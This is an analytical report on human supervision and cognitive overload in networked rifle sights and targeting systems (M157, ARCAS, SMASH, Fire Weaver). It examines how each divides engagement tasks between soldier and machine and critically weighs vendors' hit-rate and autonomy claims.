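# Human supervision and cognitive overload in networked weapon targeting aids

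## The steps from seeing a target to firing, and which of them a machine can take

A networked weapon targeting aid is a sight or soldier-worn display that exchanges data with other soldiers or sensors and helps its user find, share, aim at or fire on targets. Some are rifle scopes with a built-in camera and computer. Others are goggles or chest-mounted phones that show a map, a video feed or a mark over a doorway. The US Army has worked on this kind of equipment since the 1990s. The soldier carrying it usually still decides whether to shoot, but now has more to look at while deciding.

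Human supervision means a person's ability to understand, approve, refuse or stop what a machine proposes or does. How much supervision a soldier keeps depends on which steps the machine has taken over. Finding a target, judging it and hitting it are different jobs, and a machine that does one well may not help with the others.

### From search to shot

An infantry engagement has roughly eight steps: search, detect, recognise, identify, decide, aim, fire and assess. The U.S. Army's rifle manual, *TC 3-22.9* (2016), covers these steps under two headings, target acquisition and the shot process.

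The soldier first scans quickly for obvious signs of the enemy. If he finds none, he scans again slowly, then searches particular spots with a magnified or thermal optic, asking where he would be if he were the enemy. He looks for any shape, colour, heat source or movement that seems out of place. He must then classify anything he finds as friend, foe or noncombatant. If there are several threats, he ranks them, putting first those that can defeat his unit and are preparing to do so. Between equal threats, the rule of thumb is near before far, frontal before flank, and stationary before moving.

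The shot process begins only then. The soldier steadies the weapon, lines up the sights, allows for distance and movement, controls his breathing and presses the trigger without disturbing the aim. Afterwards he follows through, calls the shot and evaluates it. He can break off at any point before the weapon fires. The U.S. Army leaves the soldier to decide whether, when and how to engage, and he bears the ultimate responsibility for firing. It also recommends the shot process as a way to concentrate on one mental task at a time, which is hard to reconcile with a display that presents several.

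A newer Army circular extends the sequence from the single rifleman to teams, crews and platoons. It describes linked tasks for applying combat power to "a confirmed threat", according to a trade-site notice, Soldier Systems' *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*. Confirming the threat is the difficult part. The notice also lists reducing or eliminating fratricide, the killing of one's own side, as one of the circular's purposes.

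### What it means to identify someone

Soldiers call the middle steps of the sequence detection (noticing that something is there), recognition (telling what kind of thing it is), and identification (telling whose it is or whether it may be attacked). Sensor engineers use the same three words but mean something narrower by identification.

In 1958, John Johnson devised a way to calculate the probability that an observer detects an object through an optical system. Later models added weather, scene content and object placement, according to the Sandia National Laboratories report *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*. By then the US Army had good definitions of acquisition levels for tanks, trucks and helicopters, but much less for people. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005) wrote new definitions for human targets in urban fighting in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables For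 Human Targets, Urban Operations*.

By their definition, an observer has detected something when he acts to look closer, such as by changing magnification or switching sensors. The object may have no military interest, and several false alarms (alerts with no real target) typically come before a detection. Recognising a person, on their scale, can mean seeing that he carries a long object in two hands. Identifying him means telling whether it is a "Rifle or rake or shovel". A still finer level means telling an M16 from an AK-47, or picking one face out of a crowd.

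None of these levels confirms which side the person is on. The older definitions, from about 1992, included allegiance in identification, which made some sense for tanks because the model often reveals the army. Self and colleagues removed it. They argue that to tell a combatant from a noncombatant, an observer has to combine several observations with what he already knows of the situation, then consider all of it against the rules of engagement. A sensor can therefore achieve "identification" in the engineers' sense while the soldier still doesn't know whether the person is a combatant. Anyone reading a claim that a sight identifies targets should check which sense its maker means.

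### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to describe how work is divided between person and machine. It separates four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of them to a different degree within the same system, from not at all to completely.

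A ten-level scale describes how far the choice of action is automated. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At level five, it proposes one option and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it carries out the option unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. If a distracted soldier does nothing, the action therefore goes ahead at level six but not at level five.

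The model was not made for rifles, but the engagement steps fit onto it reasonably well.

| Step | Question to settle | Stage of automation | What a machine might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Where should I look? | Gathering information | Sweep an area with a camera or drone |
| Detect | Is something there? | Gathering information, with some analysis | Mark a shape or movement |
| Recognise | What kind of thing is it? | Analysing information | Label it as a person, vehicle or drone |
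| Identify | Whose is it, and may I attack it? | Analysing information | Show the reported positions of friendly soldiers |
| Decide | Do I shoot, and at which one? | Choosing an action | Rank the targets or propose one |
| Aim | Where do I point? | Carrying out, after a calculation | Work out range and move the aiming mark |
| Fire | When does the shot go? | Carrying out | Time the release of the shot |
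| Assess | What happened? | Gathering information again | Keep the target in view |

Aided target recognition (AiTR) software marks possible targets in an image for a person to judge, and it belongs in the upper half of the table. Fire control, the part of a weapon system that works out where to aim and sometimes when to fire, belongs in the lower half. Among current products, the US Army's M157 sight helps with aiming, the Israeli SMASH sight helps with both aiming and when to fire, and Fire Weaver, also Israeli, helps soldiers pass targets to each other.

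Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models like the four-stage one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move away from constrained, artificial experiments. Infantry combat seems to fit a fixed sequence poorly, since a soldier under fire may have decided who the enemy is before finding him. The four stages are still a good way to record whether a person or a machine does each task, but it would be unwise to predict a soldier's behaviour from them. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it.

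### An invented patrol

Suppose four soldiers halt at dusk at the edge of a village. The patrol leader looks at a wall 250 metres away and sees nothing. A moment later, her weapon sight draws a box around a warm, upright shape beside it. The sight has gathered information better than she did.

The box would look the same around a sentry with a rifle, a farmer with a shovel, or a man from the neighbouring squad who has wandered too far east. The map on her chest shows no friendly soldier at the wall, but one squad's radio has been failing all afternoon, so a friendly soldier could be there without appearing on the map. She keeps watching as the man leans the long object against the wall and begins to scrape mud off it. It is a shovel, and she lowers the weapon.

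If she had decided to fire, the sight could have measured the distance and corrected her aim better than she could have by eye, whether the man was a farmer or a sentry. The sight was good at finding and aiming, but it provided only a box around him and an incomplete map to help her work out who he was and whether to shoot him.

The box also kept the patrol leader's attention on one wall for perhaps twenty seconds, an effect that is not in the table. Nobody in the scene has said what was happening across the street during that time.

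### Workload and how to measure it

Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up, but researchers have never agreed on much beyond that. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a count of 68 definitions, which variously focus on the task, the person's effort or the resulting performance.

Most studies use the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988, after three years of research, to assess the experience of pilots in automated aircraft. After finishing a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, they also choose which of the six mattered more in each of fifteen pairs, and these choices determine the weight of each rating. The weights added little, and the recommended version now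 is the plain average on a scale from 0 to 100.

That score is easy to over-interpret because ratings do not rise in a straight line with load. A score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60, and two groups who did nothing but wait still scored 12.0 and 14.8. A single rating after the event also blends the worst moment with the average and the total. This hides important information about a soldier's workload, since a mission may include half an hour of walking and three critical seconds. Climbing in body armour also raises the physical demand rating, and therefore the overall score, whatever display the soldier wears.

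Babaei and colleagues point out that people under a heavy load often work harder to hold their performance steady, which strains them. A soldier who does this may hit every target but have no capacity left to handle a surprise. Performance also affects how heavy the load feels, since people who have just failed at a task tend to feel that it was more demanding.

Researchers can look for that missing reserve by adding a small secondary task, such as pressing a button at each tone, and measuring how much performance on it suffers as the main task gets harder. The National Academies, in guidance on measuring soldiers' workload, connect the technique with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea of attention as a limited resource. However, the secondary task adds to the soldier's load, and a sensible soldier will drop it when the situation becomes serious. A listening task can also miss a visual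 overload, because a visual and an auditory task interfere with each other less than two visual tasks do.

Researchers can record heart rate and breathing throughout a mission without questioning soldiers or giving them an extra task. But both respond to running, heat and fear as well as mental workload, and no bodily measure has proved valid across all kinds of task. Breathing is especially hard to interpret in riflemen, because they deliberately control it when they shoot.

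Several imperfect measures of workload, used together, often fail to converge on the truth. Babaei and colleagues review studies in which different workload measures moved differently when the task changed, and their own experiment found little agreement between NASA-TLX and a rival questionnaire. Those were computer tasks, not combat, but the same caution applies. A lower NASA-TLX score shows that people felt less loaded, but showing that they had attention to spare requires separate evidence.

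### Overload and situation awareness

Cognitive overload is the point at which tasks demand more than a person can give and performance falls. *A Proposed Methodology to Assess Cognitive Overload* (2023), by the US Army researchers Patton and Rubinstein, uses the fall in performance as the test for overload and limits the term to people juggling several separate tasks. By this definition, a person can be overloaded without being tired. If two tasks arrive together, one has to wait, and the wait alone can lower performance. The test is limited because performance also falls for other reasons, and because it misses people who are barely coping.

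Patton and Rubinstein's example is the Android Team Awareness Kit (ATAK), a phone app that gives soldiers maps, messages, video and the positions of friendly troops. By informal accounts, a soldier can become so absorbed in it that a comrade has to steer him around obstacles. They proposed to compare squad missions using ATAK with missions using radio and paper maps, once with events spread out and once with events overlapping. They expected soldiers to work more slowly and less accurately when events overlapped. The paper describes the planned experiment and reports no results. In 2023, seven years after US special operations soldiers had received ATAK, they wrote that little or no research existed on how people perform with it.

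Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness*, a 1997 chapter on soldiers' displays, lists four threats to it in battle: information overload, data that nobody has combined, rapid change, and uncertainty from missing information. Overcoming these problems was a major goal of Land Warrior, the Army's early programme for a soldier-worn computer. Giving soldiers more information can reduce their uncertainty but worsen the overload.

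Researchers usually measure situation awareness with probe questions. They freeze a simulation, hide the displays and ask questions such as where the nearest friendly team is or which way the enemy is moving, then compare the answers with the facts. This tests what participants know, whereas a self-rating would test only their confidence. But it interrupts the task, depends partly on memory, and covers only what the researcher thought to ask. Soldiers who have seen the questions before may also start watching for the answers. Researchers can't freeze a real firefight, so in field studies they have to ask questions by radio, which adds to the workload, or wait until afterwards, when people have begun to forget.

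### Why armies want these aids

Small drones are at present the most urgent reason to automate aiming. In May 2026 the maker of the SMASH sight announced a US Army order worth about $10.7 million, which Army Recognition (2026), a defence news site, linked to the need for individual soldiers to defend themselves in the last seconds of a drone attack. Task & Purpose (2026) reported that a Pentagon task force had ordered just over 200 of the same sights for $6.1 million two months earlier. Drones are small and fast, and a rifleman can hardly judge by eye how far ahead of one to aim. There is nobody aboard to identify, though someone still has to determine whose drone it is.

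Human targets also appear only briefly. American infantry learn to time their rushes forward with the phrase "I'm up, he sees me, I'm down!", which Task & Purpose quotes from the platoon assault drill and which takes two or three seconds to say. A defender has about that long to find the runner, confirm he is a target, aim and fire, so any second a machine saves in the search helps.

Formica and Myers (2025), two US infantry officers, tested shooting accuracy for *Rate of Fire Against Men*. They stapled paper plates over the vital area of five target silhouettes and counted the holes after each fire team attacked a bunker with live ammunition. By day, 45 teams put an average of 10.15 per cent of their rounds through the plates. The night average was 5.52 per cent. After a week of retraining, 39 teams averaged 16.69 per cent by day. Across the two daytime runs, about one round in eight went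 through a plate.

Armies could easily read too much into these figures, which Formica and Myers insist apply to one unit at one time. Nobody was shooting back, so the exercise does little to show how fear affects shooting. The teams in the second run shot somewhat better despite first marching some six kilometres under load, although the difference was not statistically significant. A round that missed the plate may still have hit the silhouette. Each fire team also includes a light machine gun, whose purpose is to add volume of fire. The teams that fired most tended to have the lowest hit percentages, so some of the misses came from how fast the teams chose to shoot, which a better aiming mark would not by itself have changed.

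The Army also expects the aids to help soldiers think. Its researchers want to connect AiTR to small drones that search an area by themselves. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* lists the aims as less fatigue, better situation awareness and faster, more accurate decisions. Each of these goals needs its own test. A drone that flies itself frees the soldier from steering it, but someone still has to look at what it finds, and Patton and Rubinstein count targeting aids and sensors among the tools that could overload the soldier.

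## How computerised rifle sights divide a shot between soldier and machine

A computerised rifle sight may only improve the aim, or it may also look for targets or time the shot. The American M157 mainly corrects the aim. The Israeli ARCAS adds alerts for movement and gunfire, and the Israeli SMASH controls when the rifle fires. Their makers wrote most of the public descriptions, so it is fairly clear what the soldier and the sight each do, but much less clear how well the sights work.

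### The M157 corrects the aim

The M157 is the telescopic sight on the US Army's new infantry rifle and automatic rifle. It has one to eight times magnification and a digital display over the ordinary view. It also has a laser rangefinder, a ballistic calculator, air sensors, a compass, aiming lasers and a wireless link between soldiers, according to the US Army's *Army awards Next Generation Squad Weapon contract* (2022). Its maker, Vortex Optics, won a contract in 2022 for up to 250,000 of them over ten years. Units began receiving the sight in March 2024, according to *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)* from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. DOT&E also notes that soldiers kept complaining about the sight's ergonomics.

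The soldier finds and identifies the target and decides to shoot. He points the sight at it and presses a button. The sight measures the distance and air conditions, calculates how far the bullet will drop and shows a corrected aiming point. He moves the rifle until that point lies on the target, and pulls the trigger as he would on any other rifle. Vortex says the whole calculation takes tenths of a second. In *Vortex Optics XM157 Overview*, Graf handled an XM157 without firing it and saw the corrected aiming point appear in under a second.

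The soldier still has to judge the wind. According to Graf, the factory setting adds marks on either side of the aiming point for a ten-mile-an-hour wind blowing straight across, and the soldier must estimate how the real wind compares. He also chooses what to measure, and if he ranges the wall behind a man, the sight will correct for the distance to the wall. If the battery dies, the sight still works as an ordinary scope because its crosshair is etched into the glass.

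Vortex also mentions display modes that go beyond aiming, showing waypoints, fields of fire and "identified threats". It describes no way for the sight to identify anyone, so another person or machine must judge who is a threat, and Vortex doesn't explain which. The soldier would see the mark but not the reasons for it.

### ARCAS adds alerts

The Israeli company Elbit Systems unveiled ARCAS, short for Assault Rifle Combat Application System, in September 2021. A small computer in the rifle's forward grip processes the picture from the sight and overlays information on the scene, either in the sight or on an eyepiece. The soldier controls it with a joystick. The computer also takes in data from command networks and from other ARCAS users in the team, according to the company's announcement, carried in *Elbit Systems Unveils ARCAS* (Valpolini, 2021).

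The soldier decides where to point the rifle. Software scans the sight's image for movement and sources of fire, and alerts him when it finds either. He works out what caused the alert and decides how to respond. If he chooses to shoot, the system estimates the range without a laser and corrects the aim, and he fires. Elbit Systems' *ARCAS* (2021) also lists automatic target recognition and "fire control" among the functions, but Elbit's public descriptions do not mention the machine releasing the shot.

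Elbit's managers seem to have overstated what the alerts can detect. In *New rifle computer systems extend AI revolution to infantry soldiers*, Lappin (2021) quotes Arie Chernobrov, who ran the factory, as saying that when something moves near a soldier, the motion detector "will alert him to the presence of an enemy". Chernobrov gave the example of someone crossing a window, but a motion detector cannot tell whether that person is an enemy or a resident closing the shutters.

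Elbit also lists friend-or-foe identification as a function but does not explain how it works. If it relies on positions reported over the network, it has the same weakness as the patrol leader's map, which could fail to show a friend who was there.

Israel Grinwald, an Elbit vice president, told Lappin that avoiding overload was one of the central design challenges, since the system was meant for infantry storming hilltops and "not for pilots". The system addresses this partly by letting soldiers choose their applications. A commander might run the navigation display while a machine gunner runs motion detection. This reduces what each of them has to look at, but somebody has to decide before the fight which alerts each soldier can do without.

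### An alert at 580 metres

Elbit states that ARCAS can detect a human target at 580 metres, recognise one at 250 and identify one at 120. These figures appear on its product page, *Assault Rifle Combat Application System*, and Kotlarski and Cranny-Evans (2021) reported them on Elbit's authority in *DSEI 2021*. They are best read as rough, because Elbit does not specify the weather, the target's posture or the probability of success, and it gives a single set of ranges for two different thermal sensors.

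Even so, the gaps between the numbers are large. Suppose the system detects a person 580 metres away who is walking straight towards the soldier at an ordinary pace of about 1.4 metres a second. The soldier can expect to wait nearly four minutes to recognise what kind of thing is approaching, and another minute and a half to identify it. If the person stands still, the soldier can do neither unless somebody moves closer or brings a better optic.

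The area in view grows with the square of the distance, so ARCAS can detect a person over an area about 23 times as large as the area in which it can identify one. If people were scattered evenly over flat, open country, about 96 out of every 100 within detection range would be too far away to identify. In a town, streets and walls shorten the view, so a much larger share of alerts would come from within 120 metres.

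Four minutes' warning gives a soldier in a good position plenty of time to take cover, radio the next squad or wait. Under fire, he may have to act on the alert alone. Either way, 120 metres may not settle the matter if Elbit uses "identification" in the sensor engineers' narrower sense.

### SMASH times the shot

The SMASH family of sights, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, controls when the rifle fires. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026) describes the firing sequence for a 740-gram version. In *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon*, Cox (2020) describes watching a company demonstrator, Devin Schweiss, go through much the same steps on a range in Las Vegas.

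The soldier points the sight at something and presses a button near his forward hand. While he holds it down, software picks out possible targets in the picture and draws a box around each. When he releases it, the software locks on to the target and tracks it. He then squeezes and holds the trigger, but the rifle does not fire yet. The sight shows him where to hold the crosshair, and he moves it towards that point. The rifle fires when it lines up, with allowance for how far a moving target will travel before the bullet arrives.

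Descriptions differ on whether the soldier or the software finds the target. The British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers* describes the software as automatically acquiring a target from the field of view, which suggests that the machine does the searching. In Smart Shooter's sequence, the soldier aims first, the software can suggest targets only in the area where the rifle is pointed, and the soldier then chooses whether to lock on. Some versions change this by accepting target information from an outside sensor and showing the soldier where to look.

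The soldier can also fire without the lock. Schweiss told Cox that the shooter can do this at any time, for example when a close target leaves no time for the procedure, and Smart Shooter advertises an instant switch back to a plain aiming dot. Pulling the trigger therefore fires the rifle immediately in one mode and after a delay in the other, so the soldier has to remember which mode the sight is in.

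People who describe the sight disagree about what to call this arrangement. Shephard Media's *The Netherlands increases accuracy with Smart Shooter* describes it as working "automatically, but not autonomously". A US Army photo caption from a 2025 exercise, which Task & Purpose reprinted, says its lock-on functions "fire automatically at its targets". According to Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026), Smart Shooter maintains that the decision to fire remains with the operator. These accounts are compatible because the soldier decides whether to shoot and at what, while the computer times the shot within a period that the soldier opens by pulling the trigger.

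### Between the trigger pull and the shot

An ordinary rifle fires as soon as the soldier pulls the trigger, but with a SMASH lock the shot may come later. Gramegna (2026), in *SMASH2000*, writes that the sight "removes the gap between intent and impact". It may well remove much of the error in that gap, but it adds a delay.

Smart Shooter's brochure doesn't give the length of the delay, which must depend on how soon the rifle comes into line. The delay could be too short to notice with a steady shooter and a stationary target, but a tired soldier following a runner might hold the trigger for much longer. Schweiss explained that if the target moves suddenly, the shooter just keeps the crosshair on it until the shot lines up.

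The situation can change in that time. The man in the box may drop his rifle and raise his hands, or a child may run up behind him. The soldier may realise from the way the man moves that he belongs to the next squad, or someone may shout to cease fire. Public descriptions of SMASH mention one test that the machine applies before releasing the shot, which is whether the rifle is lined up to hit. If the man surrenders without moving from his position, the rifle can still be lined up to hit him, and his raised hands would not affect the test.

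So the soldier has to notice the change and stop the shot himself by letting go of the trigger. According to American Security Today, the rifle fires only when it is lined up and the shooter is still holding the trigger down. Pointing it elsewhere should therefore also prevent the shot. But if he keeps the trigger pressed and the muzzle swings back through the aiming point, the same rule would let the rifle fire.

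This gives the soldier more control than an ordinary rifle does in one respect, because he can change his mind after pulling the trigger. It gives him less in another, because once he has pulled it, the rifle will fire unless he lets go, even if he is distracted. On Parasuraman and colleagues' ten-level scale, pulling the trigger in effect moves him from approving the shot (level five) to vetoing it (level six). He has to use that veto while concentrating on steering a crosshair, and nobody could react in time to a change in the last fraction of a second before the shot. Whether a held trigger gives him enough control is harder to judge than whether it works. An experiment could measure how often soldiers let go when they should, but none appears to have been published.

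The delay between trigger pull and shot looks most valuable, and most worrying, when a gunman holds a hostage. Smart Shooter promotes SMASH for shooting at someone hiding behind a human shield. The shooter "commits and pulls the trigger", and the computer then makes "the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". Holding back a badly aimed round could save the hostage's life. But the hostage can move as well as the gunman, and in its account, Smart Shooter does not say whether the software tracks the hostage. If it doesn't, the shooter must still watch the hostage throughout the delay.

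### What the hit rates measure

In a chart of "sample test results" in Smart Shooter's brochure, trainees and experienced shooters both hit with 80 per cent of first rounds using SMASH, against 20 per cent or less using an ordinary red-dot sight. They fired at moving targets 100 metres away, standing and without support. One first round in five therefore missed with SMASH, although Smart Shooter claims in the same brochure that it "ensures a first-round hit, day and night". If these results hold up, the improvement is very large, and closing the gap between novices and experts may matter even more to an army that has to train thousands of people. Smart Shooter does not state how many people took part, how fast the targets moved or how many rounds they fired.

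Gramegna relays a higher figure, a company claim of 95 per cent, and a report from the Israeli army that the sight quadrupled soldiers' chances of hitting. The army's figure is hard to interpret without the starting hit rate, because a fourfold gain could be a rise from 5 per cent to 20 or from 20 per cent to 80.

The most specific claim comes from a Dutch army trial in Austria, where a platoon fired at drones up to 200 metres away over two days in harsh weather. Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials* reports Smart Shooter's statement that the soldiers hit all 67 targets, hovering or moving, with up to three locked shots per target. This figure counts targets, not rounds, so if every drone had needed all three shots, only a third of the rounds would have hit. If each shot had an 80 per cent chance of hitting, independently of the others, three shots would bring down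 a given drone about 99 times in 100, and soldiers would bring down all 67 a little more than half the time. The Dutch result is therefore consistent with the brochure's chart and does not require a "guaranteed hit". The number of shots still matters a great deal to a soldier facing one drone, because each takes time to line up.

No independent hit rates for SMASH appear to be public. Several armies bought it after firing it in their own trials, which is some evidence that it impressed them, but the purchases don't show how often the sight missed or what the armies compared it with. The company's claim that fatigue and stress no longer affect accuracy has even less public evidence, because the published chart doesn't compare results at different levels of either. A hit rate also counts any struck target as a success, including one the soldier should not have shot.

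### Who has bought SMASH

The United States is the largest of the four buyers and testers considered here, at least by announced value. A joint counter-drone office selected SMASH in 2020. *Smart Shooter awarded contract for new SMASH 2000L rifle-mounted fire control* (Wasserbly, 2022) reports that by October 2022 the Army had ordered a lighter version and the Marine Corps had test-fired it. Gramegna adds a $13 million Army contract in May 2025. A Navy contract worth $1.8 million and a Marine Corps contract worth up to $5.8 million followed the orders of March and May 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Smart Shooter wins $5.8 million contract with US Marine Corps*.

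At the end of September 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force signed a framework agreement for up to $150 million over 36 months. According to Globes, the agreement contains no binding commitment to buy that much. The company says thousands of its sights are already in American use.

Britain first ordered 225 SMASH sights in June 2023, for £4.6 million, after an experimental battalion had tried them. Janes reported that the order was part of a five-year, £20 million framework open to all three services. Fiorenza, in *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system*, later put the total at 500, with 16 Air Assault Brigade receiving one for each platoon. With one sight per platoon, most soldiers would still carry ordinary sights, and the one with SMASH would be something of a drone specialist.

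Defense News (2022) reported that the Netherlands ordered an anti-drone version, SMASH AD, in February 2022 after about a year of tests. It may not have settled on a long-term choice, since in November 2023 the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2023) was asking companies for information about an "electro-optical aiming assistant" against drones for assault rifles. Australia has gone less far. Egozi, in *AI-Powered SMASH 3000 Fire Control System Selected for Australian Army Counter-Drone Evaluation*, reports that it chose the sight only for evaluation, within an interim set of equipment against drones. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract* reports an order from a new European market at the end of November 2026.

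### Shooting at drones and shooting at people

All four countries describe their interest in SMASH mainly or wholly in terms of drones, which makes the delay before the shot much less troubling. Unlike a drone, a person can surrender or turn out to be wounded in the second or two that the soldier holds the trigger, and whether he is a lawful target can depend on what he is doing at that instant.

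Soldiers still have to identify drones as friendly or hostile, and the two may look alike, particularly if both sides fly the same commercial models. Looking at a drone for longer may not reveal who launched it. The useful information is more likely to come from outside the sight, such as a list of friendly flights or a warning from a radar crew. A mistake usually means losing a drone, but bullets that miss may hit people when they come down.

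The soldier also has very little time. Gramegna imagines a quadcopter arriving at 60 miles an hour. At that speed it covers the last 100 metres, Smart Shooter's stated range for hitting drones with the SMASH 3000, in less than four seconds. The soldier has to see it, lock onto it, pull the trigger and wait for the rifle to line up, perhaps more than once. Checking whose drone it is would use up much of that time, so the check has to happen earlier.

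A soldier issued the SMASH 3000 to shoot down drones can also switch it to a ground mode, which Smart Shooter rates to 300 metres by day. Egozi reports that Israeli forces use SMASH sights in close-quarter fighting as well as against drones. The SMASH 3000 has no magnification, so a soldier who locks onto a figure at 300 metres sees it no larger than with the naked eye. The sight could then help him hit someone he can't see well enough to identify. Graf's M157 lets him magnify the view eightfold before he commits to a shot, but leaves the rest of the judgement to him.

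The table divides each sight's work by task, assuming that the soldier uses the SMASH lock and the ARCAS alerts.

| Task | M157 | ARCAS | SMASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to look | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, sometimes with directions from an outside sensor |
| Detect | Soldier, with magnification | Software flags movement and sources of fire; soldier also watches | Software boxes possible targets where the soldier points |
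| Recognise | Soldier | Soldier, with some automatic target recognition | Soldier, after the software suggests a target |
| Identify | Soldier; display can show "identified threats" from elsewhere | Soldier, with a friend-or-foe function that Elbit doesn't explain | Soldier |
| Decide to shoot | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, by locking the target and pulling the trigger |
| Work out the aim | Sight measures range and corrects; soldier judges wind | System estimates range and corrects | Computer tracks the target and calculates the aiming point |
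| Point the rifle | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, following the mark |
| Choose the instant of firing | Soldier | Soldier | Computer, while the soldier holds the trigger |
| Call off the shot | Soldier, by not pulling the trigger | Soldier, by not pulling the trigger | Soldier, by not pulling the trigger or by letting go before the shot |

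## How targets are passed between soldiers, and what a trial of it found

All three sights can also receive information from other soldiers or sensors. In target hand-off, one soldier or sensor marks a position, which then appears in another soldier's sight or display. A soldier may therefore see a mark over a place he has never looked at.

Infantry have always handed targets to each other, mostly by voice. A soldier calls out a direction, a distance and a description, such as the upper window to the left of the red door, and his neighbour searches until he thinks he has found it. This is slow, and he may settle on the wrong window. A mark saves the second soldier the search, but it leaves out much of what the first would have said aloud.

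### An arrow, then a diamond

*Professional Soldier Assessment of a Rifle-mounted Target Hand-off System* (Levesque, Banko and Binsch, 2015) tested a simple version in a simulator. A soldier pointed his sight at a person, a building or any other spot and broadcast its location to the rest of his section. If a comrade was facing the wrong way, a red arrow in his sight showed him which way to turn. Once the spot came into view, a flashing red diamond appeared over it.

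Questionnaires asked the soldiers about four uses of the system: sharing targets, assigning a target to someone, marking reference points and marking civilians. Some soldiers also used the marks to find their way. The paper describes only one symbol, the diamond, for all these uses, so a soldier who saw one had to work out from the radio, or from what he could see himself, whether it marked a gunman, a bystander or a landmark.

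Suppose the patrol leader in the earlier example marks the man at the wall as soon as her sight draws a box around him. A rifleman across the street sees an arrow, turns, and finds a diamond over a standing figure holding something long. She might mean "enemy", "watch him" or "I can't tell, can you?" The rifleman knows only that his patrol leader thought the man worth marking. He may give her judgement a lot of weight, although she based it only on a box drawn by software. When she recognises the shovel, she lowers her weapon, but the diamond stays in the rifleman's sight unless she also removes the mark or says something.

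### Fire Weaver chooses who should shoot

The simulated system sent every mark to everybody. Fire Weaver, made by the Israeli company Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, also works out which weapon should engage the target. Rafael developed it with the Israeli army and defence ministry and unveiled it in 2018. It is mostly used with weapons larger than a rifle. Israel Defense's *Rendering the Target Lifecycle Factor Irrelevant* describes one demonstration that linked a mortar, a tank, a small drone, a surveillance system and a guided missile.

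In *AI on the battlefield*, Lye describes the sequence shown in a Rafael promotional video. Sensors search an area, and the system identifies and classifies possible targets. It shares their positions with every Fire Weaver user in the formation. Software then pairs each target with a weapon, based on the weapons' locations, lines of sight and remaining ammunition. The target appears automatically in the chosen shooter's sight, and he can fire.

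The calculation also takes into account the rules of engagement and the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops, according to Rafael's press release, carried in EDR Magazine's *IDF chooses RAFAEL’s FIRE WEAVER networked Sensor-to-Shooter system for its digitized battlespace* (2020). A soldier can start the process too, by marking a target himself, but he doesn't choose the weapon. Shmuel Olanski, who ran Rafael's land innovation centre, told Rojkes Dombe (2020), in *Digitizing the Battlefield*, that the soldier has no access to the factors behind the choice and could not weigh them in the time available.

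Fire Weaver places its marks by matching what the operator sees against a three-dimensional model of the area, without relying on satellite navigation. A window he aims at is then marked in everyone else's sight. Valpolini, in *Rafael Innovation Program Center*, reports that, according to Rafael, a unit can produce such a model within hours, and a more detailed model gives a more accurate position. Sharing marks this way could prevent the most common mistake in handing over a target by voice, which is looking at the wrong place, but it does not correct the first soldier if he has misjudged who is at the window.

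### Who has to agree

Cranny-Evans reports in *IDF orders Fire Weaver network fire control system* that a Rafael representative described the approval process at a London conference in January 2020. A battalion command post with a Fire Weaver terminal has to approve engagements. The operators of the sensor and the weapon must also both agree before anyone fires. The representative called this "dual-custody" control and said the sequence takes five seconds because nobody has to talk over the radio.

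This arrangement gives three people a chance to object, whereas a rifleman may decide alone. How much supervision the second operator adds depends on what he can see. If he has his own view of the window, he may notice a child whom the sensor operator missed. A missile crew behind a hill may have only the mark and the sensor's picture, and then its agreement mostly repeats the sensor operator's judgement. It is also unclear whether the five seconds include the battalion's approval, how many requests the person at the terminal might have to handle at once, and whether anyone can really decide in that time.

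Olanski gave Rojkes Dombe a different account that same month, in which an officer sets the rules for an area in advance, including how much the system may do by itself. The officer could require the battalion commander's decision for every shot in one neighbourhood, permit only precision weapons in another, and allow "a fully autonomous operation" in a third. Once he has set the rules, the system needs "no commander's approval". In Israel Defense's interview, a Rafael manager likewise said that a commander could pull the trigger himself or let the system do it under conditions he had chosen beforehand. Lye wrote in 2021 that Fire Weaver keeps a person in the loop for any decision to fire.

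The most likely explanation is that human approval is a setting that can be turned on or off. The representative in London may have described how the Israeli army meant to use Fire Weaver, and Olanski what it could do. If so, knowing that an army uses Fire Weaver reveals little about how closely people supervise it. One would also have to know which rules applied in a particular neighbourhood on a particular day, and who had set them. Under the autonomous setting, an officer makes the decision earlier and for a whole area, when they cannot know who will walk into it.

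Rafael's figures for speed also vary. The manager told Israel Defense that getting from sensor to shooter took 17 seconds in one demonstration, and that getting from an observation post to a missile launch took 40. He compared this with an average of a few minutes in Israel's 2014 war in Gaza. Rafael does not define where each measurement starts and stops, so the five-second figure could be lower because it covers a shorter part of the process, not because the system became faster.

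### Fire Weaver since 2020

Israel's defence ministry announced in February 2020 that it had bought Fire Weaver, under a contract that C4ISRNET estimated at perhaps $50 million or more. Rafael expected it to enter service within the year, but in January 2022 a company spokesperson told Savage (2022) that the army would field it across five brigades in about a year's time. There is little public reporting on what happened next. In January 2024, Globes' *Innovative systems aid Israeli ground forces in Gaza* named SMASH among the new technologies used in the war and did not mention Fire Weaver. The omission is weak evidence that Fire Weaver was not used, since the article covers only a few systems and an army has reasons not to publicise how it directs its fire.

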